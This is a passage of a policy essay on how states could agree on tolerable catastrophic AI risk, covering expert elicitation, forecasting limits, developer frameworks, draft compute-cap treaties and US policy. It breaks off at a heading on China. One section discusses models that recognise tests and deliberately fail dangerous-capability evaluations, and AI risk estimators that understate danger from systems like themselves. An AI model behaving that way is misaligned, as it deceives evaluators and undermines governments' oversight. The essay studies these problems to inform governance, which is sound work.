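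Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached made the estimates for the ransomware scenario. For each figure, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers separately. This is a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgement. It is slow, since this one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert.

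Finally, the researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty through to the result. A computer picks a value for each quantity at random from one expert's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times across all the experts. This produces a spread of possible results, so a government can see how likely the risk is to exceed its limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this technique where data are scarce.

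### How two careful teams end up 81 times apart

The table shows invented estimates by two teams for the same model. The catastrophe is a mass outbreak caused by a group that used the model to make a biological weapon.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try each year | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that a group gets the model's help despite its safeguards | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that this help leads to a working weapon | 1% | 3% |
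| Chance that the group releases the weapon and causes a mass outbreak | 10% | 30% |
| Yearly risk | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.81% (1 in 123) |

The teams' estimates differ by a factor of three at each of the four steps, which is modest for questions like these, but together these differences multiply to a factor of 81. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, Team A's estimate of the model's risk is one-tenth of the limit, while Team B's is about eight times the limit.

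The gap is this large because Team B is more pessimistic at every step. If each team were equally likely to give the higher figure at each step, they would end up 81 times apart only one time in eight, and their differences would cancel out completely more than a third of the time. Real disagreements probably cancel less often. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts, notes that an AI model's capabilities tend to rise together, so a team that thinks the model is very helpful at one step will probably think so at the next. Most current risk models still treat the steps as independent. A risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairwise correlations, and there is rarely enough data to estimate them.

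Reporting uncertainty might not reveal the disagreement. If Team A were 90% sure that each of its figures was right to within a factor of three, and the errors were independent, a simulation would put the yearly risk between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 1,100. Team A would be about 95% confident that the model met the limit, even though Team B's estimate was nine times higher than the top of this range.

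The states could combine the two estimates, but they would have to agree on a method. The ordinary average is 0.41%, four times the limit. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is 0.09%, just under the limit. SaferAI draws equally from each expert, which amounts to using the ordinary average. States would need to choose a rule before they saw the estimates, or each would argue for the rule that suited it.

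Gaps this large do occur. For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI also had a language model play several experts. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increased total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the model's. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

No record of events would show which team was right. As with the tests for self-replication, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without the event. Each trial here is a system-year, meaning one system running for one year. Meeting the looser of Stuart Russell's proposed ceilings, 1 in 100 million, would have to be shown with about 300 million system-years without a catastrophe. Running a million copies of a model would not speed this up much, because the calculation requires independent systems and the copies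 share the same flaws.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. There is no comparable record for extinction from AI, and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The most sceptical quarter of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, gave figures at least 100 times lower.

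We could not tell from a good track record who was right about rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is the same except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. They conclude that governments should not base burdensome restrictions, such as limits on open-weight models, on probability estimates they cannot justify to the people affected.

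Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended such forecasts in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because they let us track who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for numbers on questions whose answers we will soon know. But it doesn't solve the problem with rare events, because a forecaster who correctly predicts next year's AI test results may still be very wrong about the risk of extinction.

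The objection seems right about a single overall probability of extinction, but it is weaker against the separate steps of a narrower scenario, because researchers can test some of those steps.

### Working without a record of catastrophes

Structured expert judgement is the most common substitute for data, but experts can be far off. In a recent trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the three main tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the language model group to complete those tasks. The median virologist expected 40% and the median superforecaster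 16%. States that relied only on subject experts might therefore get worse estimates than states that also asked good forecasters.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. But it shows how tests of precursors, the earlier steps that a catastrophe would require, can inform an estimate. Before the results came out, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably. Forecasters also said that if 25% of novices in a future trial succeeded with a language model and 5% succeeded without one, they would raise their estimates of the outbreak risk, with the median rising from 0.3% to 0.7%.

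Other researchers have converted test results to yearly risk in similar ways. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

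These results are fairly close, given that they concern different events and different abilities. This is encouraging for a common method, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters may anchor on a published median. States could guard against this by having their teams submit estimates before seeing anyone else's and again afterwards, then publishing both rounds.

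Another possible substitute is to use conservative bounds, replacing each best guess with the most pessimistic plausible value. If both teams used three times their best guess at every step, their estimates would rise 81-fold. Team A's would then match Team B's original estimate, but Team B's would reach 66% a year, which hardly anyone would believe. It makes more sense to add one margin at the end, much as the Berkeley researchers left a gap between "substantial" and "severe" help with weapons.

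This kind of margin covers errors in the scenarios a team has modelled, but not scenarios it has left out. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that many current methods might therefore give only a lower bound on total risk, which can show that a model exceeds the limit but not that it meets it.

States could also use the probabilities only in negotiations, and write the limit itself in terms of capabilities and safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's version of this approach. Society, preferably through regulators, first chooses how much risk to tolerate. Experts then translate that tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, so that once a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous task, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness.

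In the example, Team B would accept the model if its safeguards let through at most 3.7% of groups instead of 30%, since 3 × 3.7% × 3% × 30% is about 1 in 1,000. Inspectors could check this by hiring people to try to get past the safeguards. But by Team A's figures, the model would meet the limit with no safeguards, so the two states would still have to bargain over the requirement, as they would over the pass mark for a self-replication test.

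### What developers' own frameworks state

Developers could make this bargaining easier by publishing the risk they accept and how they calculate it, but hardly any do. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could close much of the shortfall.

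All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. No company set a numerical standard for how often its safeguards could fail, the figure the two teams would have to negotiate.

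The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. SaferAI also scored the companies against its own framework and had helped G42, which came third, write its policy. Several companies have probably changed their frameworks since the study came out in December 2025. Still, anyone can easily confirm from the documents that the tolerances are missing.

Regulation does not yet require a common format either. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice lets developers express a risk estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix or a score such as "moderate". A regulator therefore can't tell whether a risk that one company rates "moderate" is higher or lower than a risk that another puts at 1 in 1,000.

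### Joint testing, shared evidence and standards

Governments have made the most progress on testing. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China, belong to a network of AI safety institutes set up in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By July 2025 it had held three joint testing exercises. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third tested AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that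 the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

These exercises gave institutes practice in running the same tests but did not produce a joint estimate of catastrophic risk. Members have since agreed on some general principles. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network, lists eight in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026). For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, let others repeat their tests and report their uncertainty. The document also lists as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models at all. The network is therefore still some way from a common method of turning test results into probabilities.

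The network completed its first joint guidance in Seoul in mid-2026, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, settings and scoring rules, and how hard evaluators should work to bring out a model's full ability. If Teams A and B both followed it, their estimates of whether the model's help leads to a working weapon would probably move closer. Their estimates of how many groups would try could still differ threefold, because those depend on intelligence that governments rarely share.

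National interests affect even technical guidance. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of its AI centre's efforts, and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That may help keep the United States involved, but China did not help write the guidance and would have less reason to accept it as neutral.

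The International AI Safety Report, written by Bengio's panel from the Bletchley summit, reaches more countries. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It gives governments a common summary of the evidence and a common vocabulary, and sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Ziosi and colleagues, for instance, take their definition of general-purpose AI from the 2026 edition. If two teams start from the report, any disagreements between them should at least be about the same questions. But the report does not prescribe a method for combining the evidence into a yearly probability.

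Formal standards have mostly harmonised the order of steps in risk management. Under ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 standard for managing AI risk, an organisation identifies risks, analyses them, compares them with its criteria and then reduces them where necessary. But each organisation chooses its own criteria, so Team A and Team B could both follow the standard and reach results that differ by a factor of 81.

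Some workshop participants wanted an international body to compare several independently built risk models, as the IPCC does with climate models. Teams that disagreed about the total risk might still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, and governments could act on that without waiting for agreement on the total.

### Moving baselines and models that recognise tests

States would also have to measure marginal risk against the same baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Even if states agreed to compare every model with a world without AI, doing so would get harder each year. As attackers use AI routinely, researchers can no longer learn from real attacks how often people would have succeeded without it. They would have to test volunteers without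 access to AI, as Active Site did with its internet-only group. States could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing on baseline figures soon and keeping them fixed.

Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because a common method could lead every state to the same wrong answer. If a model deliberately fails a test of a dangerous task, two institutes that follow the same guidance may both record that it can't do the task, and both would then estimate the risk too low. If only one institute corrected for this, by assuming that the model's real ability was ten times its measured ability, the two would report risks ten times apart from identical test results. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected a test when AISI evaluated it, so states would need a rule for such cases from the start.

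Using AI to make the estimates adds to the problem. SaferAI used a language model because its nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, far more than nine experts had time to provide. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that such estimators may become biased as they grow more capable and more aware that their answers affect decisions about AI. A model could understate the danger from systems like itself, and this would be hard to detect without a record of catastrophes to compare its estimates against. If states allowed AI estimators, they could at least require models from several developers and have people check a random sample of the answers.

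## Draft treaties that write a risk limit into their text

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties to limit frontier AI. States have no common method for estimating a model's risk, and the drafts deal with this in two ways. Some would forbid any model with "unacceptable" risk and let a council or a network of institutes decide which models qualify. Others would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation, which inspectors can count. Neither approach requires states to agree on a maximum probability of catastrophe.

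### Treaties that limit risk directly

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose that states work in two stages. They would first sign a framework convention, which sets out common aims and principles, and then negotiate separate agreements called protocols with specific duties. States protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did not limit any chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol did two years later. The AI convention would not contain a risk limit either. An early protocol on public safety would sort AI systems into four tiers:

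- Negligible risk: states need no common rules, though each may regulate such systems itself.
- Manageable risk: anyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets common standards, which could include outside safety tests and protection against theft.
- Tolerable risk: only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until better safeguards bring its risk down to a tolerable level.

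"Tolerable" is much stricter here than in British nuclear safety, where a company may run a plant with a tolerable risk as long as it keeps reducing that risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would take AI systems with a tolerable risk away from companies because competitors may cut corners on safety. A joint laboratory would have no competitors, but the whole world would still bear the consequences of its mistakes.

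A council would make the political decisions, including where to draw the lines between tiers. A scientific commission would assess which tier each type of system belonged in, and an agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance. The council could look to limits in other industries, such as the usual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on severe damage to a reactor core, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't suggest a number for AI. They would ban unacceptable systems, but a state could allow one if the international community authorised it.

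The same treaty could turn out permissive or very strict. If AI progressed slowly and methods of controlling it improved, nearly all systems would fall in the lower two tiers. If AI progressed quickly and control methods did not, even the joint laboratory would have to hold back. This flexibility would help the treaty last, but governments would have to sign without knowing how much it would restrict their companies.

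Where scientists disagree about a system's risk, regulators would rely on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. In the hypothetical case above, one team put a model's yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 123. The council would act on 1 in 123 if it considered that estimate reasonable. This would give developers a reason to improve the science, since better evidence could rule out the most pessimistic estimates. But the government of a country that is home to a leading developer would also have a reason to call the high estimates unreasonable.

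Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty, under which development could continue unless the risks became unacceptable. Auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. This would greatly increase the institutes' power, since governments now usually test models only if the developers agree.

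States would still have to define "unacceptable", because otherwise two institutes could respond to the same finding in opposite ways and both claim to be following the treaty. Suppose the auditors found that a model added 1 in 2,000 to the yearly chance of a mass outbreak. One institute might want a pause because this is far above the British limit for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more. Another might let the developer continue because it expected the model to speed up vaccine research.

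The audits would not settle such a disagreement. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. States could define "unacceptable" in the treaty as a particular result in such a trial, which would turn the risk limit into a capability threshold.

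### Treaties that limit computation

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, sets two thresholds. Above 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and probabilistic risk assessments. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would have to prohibit AI systems altogether, including their possession and military use. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²¹ as the treaty's threshold, which is where regulation starts, not the prohibition. The draft would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they needed.

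The researcher Tolga Bilge's draft is similar in structure to the framework convention's upper tiers, but it sets numerical compute limits. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower limit is strict enough to cover GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in 2020.

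*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let anyone carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and could use only approved techniques. Larger runs would be illegal. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. The researchers call these numbers their best guesses.

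The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for this, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would only have to prove how much computation the developer used, which largely avoids the testing problem of a simple ban on superintelligence.

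*Chapter 8* (Aguirre, 2025) of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay rather than a treaty text, proposes capping the computation used to train AI at 10²⁷ FLOP and the computation used to run it at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The second cap is roughly the full speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It covers a gap in the other compute limits, because developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. It would also limit how fast a dangerous system could act.

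Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that hardly any of its computation counts. The MIRI draft closes this loophole by counting operations in any format.

### DeepSeek-V3 under each draft

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and let anyone download it. According to the MIRI researchers, training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafts differ greatly in how they would treat a model of this size.

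| Draft | Limit | Result for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Assessed risk | Any of the four tiers, depending on the commission's assessment |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Compute threshold, then audits | Supervised if over the threshold, and paused if the institutes judged its risk unacceptable |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, even for people who already have a copy |
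| Bilge | 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Permitted only in the joint laboratory |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training banned, but people could keep using existing copies |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Permitted, subject to national rules |

DeepSeek-V3 is now two years old and much weaker than today's leading models, so it is hard to argue that it poses an intolerable risk. Three of the drafts would still have stopped DeepSeek from training it. The MIRI researchers accept this because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they want a buffer in case algorithms improve. They would let people keep the models they already have, partly because a recall is impractical. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and many were available for download.

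Under the MIRI draft, companies could still adapt DeepSeek-V3, but each run could use at most 10²³ FLOP, a thirtieth of the model's original training compute. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need the inspectors' approval.

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than Miotti's or MIRI's because it is mainly meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre would leave less powerful general systems to regulators, because regulation suits grey areas better than a ban does. The choice between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ depends on how much risk states will accept that a system between those limits will be uncontrollable. A compute limit therefore implies a tolerance for risk, even though the treaty doesn't include one.

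### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

States have used measurable proxies for danger before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The limit hindered the development of larger warheads, and each side could estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. But the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure yields.

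Unlike a limit in kilotons, a fixed limit on computation allows more capable models over time, because algorithms improve. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2024. On this trend, a developer could have matched it a year later with 10²⁴ FLOP, the proposed limit. After a little over five years, the requirement would fall below 10²² FLOP, and anyone could train an equivalent model without approval in about a week on 16 H100 chips.

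Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Algorithms may also improve faster as AI systems do more of the research.

The MIRI draft would therefore also ban research on more efficient training methods. Compliance would be much harder to verify than the size of a data centre, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm. The researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and monitor where they work. This plan is less convincing now than in 2025, because AI leads more of the research at companies such as Anthropic and inspectors would have to monitor AI agents as well as people.

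Like a risk limit for each model, a compute limit for each run does not cap the total risk. States could limit the number of large runs they license each year, but they would need to know the risk of each run to set that limit.

### Changing the limit

Most treaties stay equally strict if the parties cannot agree on a change, but a compute limit weakens over time because the same number of operations allows more capable models every year. A state that wanted a weaker limit would only have to block every proposal to lower it.

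Miotti's draft calls for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. An international agency would eventually take over adjusting them, but the parties would first have to negotiate its creation. The draft has no voting rule for the conference, so a state could insist on consensus and block any reduction. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the capability allowed under the limit would also triple between annual meetings. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would reduce the growth between reviews to about 20%.

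Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The researchers see the veto as protection against pressure to relax the limits. It would prevent either country from raising a threshold alone, but it would also let either one stop the other from lowering it. Other parties could only recommend amendments and would be bound by whatever the two council members agreed.

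The council's power over exceptions also changed between drafts. *Article IV* of the earlier If Anyone Builds It draft, which accompanied a book by two MIRI researchers, required a two-thirds vote to grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology. The later draft lets the head of the technical body grant them unless a council member objects.

In the framework convention, the council would revise both the protocol and the lines between tiers. A limit on risk would not need revising every time algorithms improved, since the commission could move a more capable system into a higher tier. In *Urging an International AI Treaty*, Bilge's supporters chose a procedure for lowering compute thresholds. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for the voting rule. A two-thirds majority of its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the decision binds the minority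 too.

States would also need a rule for lifting a ban. Miotti's agency could lift one once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The MIRI researchers suggest waiting until scientists have a years-long record of solving AI control problems and broadly agree that their methods work. Neither condition specifies how small the remaining chance of disaster would have to be, so states would still have to choose a tolerable level before ending the ban.

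### Checking compliance

Inspectors can count computation because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Miotti's draft would have states report where they keep large numbers of these chips. Under the draft, independent evaluators should also be able to investigate, but later negotiations would set the procedure. Under Bilge's plan, an international commission would monitor compliance. The framework convention's agency would monitor both states and companies.

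The MIRI draft has the most detailed verification rules of the group. Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. States would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors could also question researchers, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

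Hidden chips would be the main weakness. The researchers think intelligence services could probably find a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one of 1,000. At the speed they assume, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 12 days for 1,000 chips and about 28 hours for 10,000. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, but a large secret cluster could finish an illegal run before anyone became suspicious.

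The council would also have to approve such inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. The researchers modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty's rule is much stronger, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft partly compensates for its weaker rule by having the two countries run their own verification programmes and forbidding states to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

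Aguirre would build much of the verification into the chips. A chip could report its location and block connections to chips outside an approved group. A regulator could license a fixed amount of computation at a time and shut a model down by declining to renew the licence. Phones already use similar security features, but the MIRI researchers estimate that versions able to withstand attacks by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Governments would also have to decide who controls the licences, since neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other switch off its data centres.

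### Responding to violations

A treaty has to deal with violations by both companies and states. Scholefield and colleagues propose a power to pause development, which could stop a company whose government cooperated. It would do less against a government that told the company to continue.

Miotti's draft would require each state to practise stopping a training run quickly and to report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The permanent members include the United States and China, either of which could veto measures against itself. Under the framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the agency would recommend a response, the convention's own council would decide on sanctions, and a separate body would settle disputes. These institutions could respond to most violations without the Security Council, but their power over the two leading AI countries would depend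 on the convention council's voting rules, which the proposal does not specify.

The MIRI council could demand more monitoring, make a state give up chips or call for sanctions. These decisions would also need consensus, so the council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. The draft's strongest enforcement measure would therefore let a state act without the council's approval if it had credible evidence that another state was trying to build superintelligence. It could sabotage the other state's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The council would review the action afterwards.

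The other parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to keep that promise after an air strike on its territory. The draft would also permit attacks on states that had never signed, citing the right to self-defence. Many international lawyers would dispute this, because the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. The threat of attack might still deter smaller countries, but it would be much less credible against the two countries that matter most.

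The drafts also differ on how a state can leave. Miotti's treaty would let a state withdraw after six months' notice. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and other states could still attack its AI facilities afterwards. The MIRI draft's conditions make leaving less attractive, but they may also make governments less willing to join.

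### Proposals from 2026

In September 2026, Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from AI company leaders require urgent international legal efforts. The same month, Miotti called for governments to prohibit superintelligence. The 2023 draft had already included such a ban alongside its compute cap.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the company wants frontier developers to agree on how far their systems may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human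 control if people could no longer understand it.

This proposal addresses the danger more directly than a compute cap, and better algorithms would not weaken it. But it is meant for companies and is not a treaty, and someone would have to measure how far a system surpassed people. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks but not at others, so developers could disagree about whether a system had exceeded a limit. States could combine the two by keeping a compute cap as the default and letting a developer exceed it only after independent testers had checked its safeguards.

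Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that a government or company that cheated by secretly building superintelligence might gain so much that no ordinary penalty would deter it. Manheim therefore wants people to agree publicly that cheaters should lose more than they gain, and to expect a future superintelligence to enforce this. If the system shared widely held human values, it would recognise the betrayal and could refuse to reward its creators.

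The threat would work only if potential cheaters believed their system would put the public agreement above their orders. A government might try to train its system to be completely loyal. Manheim replies that building such a system would be reckless, since its creators could not trust it either, but a government willing to break a treaty might take that risk. The idea needs no inspectors and could add some deterrence to a treaty that had them. As Manheim acknowledges, companies and countries would still have to agree on the rules that nobody may break.

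## The positions of the United States, China and the European Union

Any of these treaties would need the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models. Support from the European Union would also help, because those companies want to sell there. None of the three has proposed a maximum level of risk that would apply to everyone. The US government rejects international governance of AI, but has agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents. China wants global rules made through the United Nations, but hasn't said how strict they should be. The EU can fine developers and order a model off its market, but it lets each company propose how much risk is acceptable.

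### The United States

In May 2024, the US government promised in Seoul to help identify thresholds for severe AI risk. By September 2025, under a new president, it had reversed its position. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the US government called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". Kratsios (2026) told the India AI Impact Summit that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people.

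The administration also doubts that the worst risks are real. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Kratsios described existential risk as an "ideological fixation". A government that believes this has little reason to negotiate a limit on that risk. The administration takes smaller dangers more seriously in its policy documents. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends research on controlling AI systems and government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. In September 2025 President Trump proposed an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with AI helping to verify compliance, though this would not limit AI itself.

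In 2026 the United States continued to distinguish between global rules and specific threats. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official opposed frameworks from international bodies, but that the government was still talking with allies about joint responses to certain security threats. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the executive order on testing that Trump signed in June asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, so it would not let officials stop the release of a model they found to be dangerous.

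At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who fear the technology to those who warned about climate change (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He said the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law, so this approach would do little to prevent a catastrophe. It also would not require anyone to decide how much risk is tolerable.

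Trump sounded more open in early November, when Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) has "globalist regulation" instead, as does Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Both versions rule out a limit set by the UN, but a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law or make a deal with China. One who opposes any robust regulation would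 probably do neither.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three congressional proposals to let the government block dangerous AI models in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have to decide without them which models to block.

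A regulator that can block dangerous models has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Any of these bills could therefore give the United States a national limit, even if the limit emerged only from the regulator's decisions. None of them is law, and each would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must report critical safety incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident, so each developer decides what probability is acceptable.

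### China

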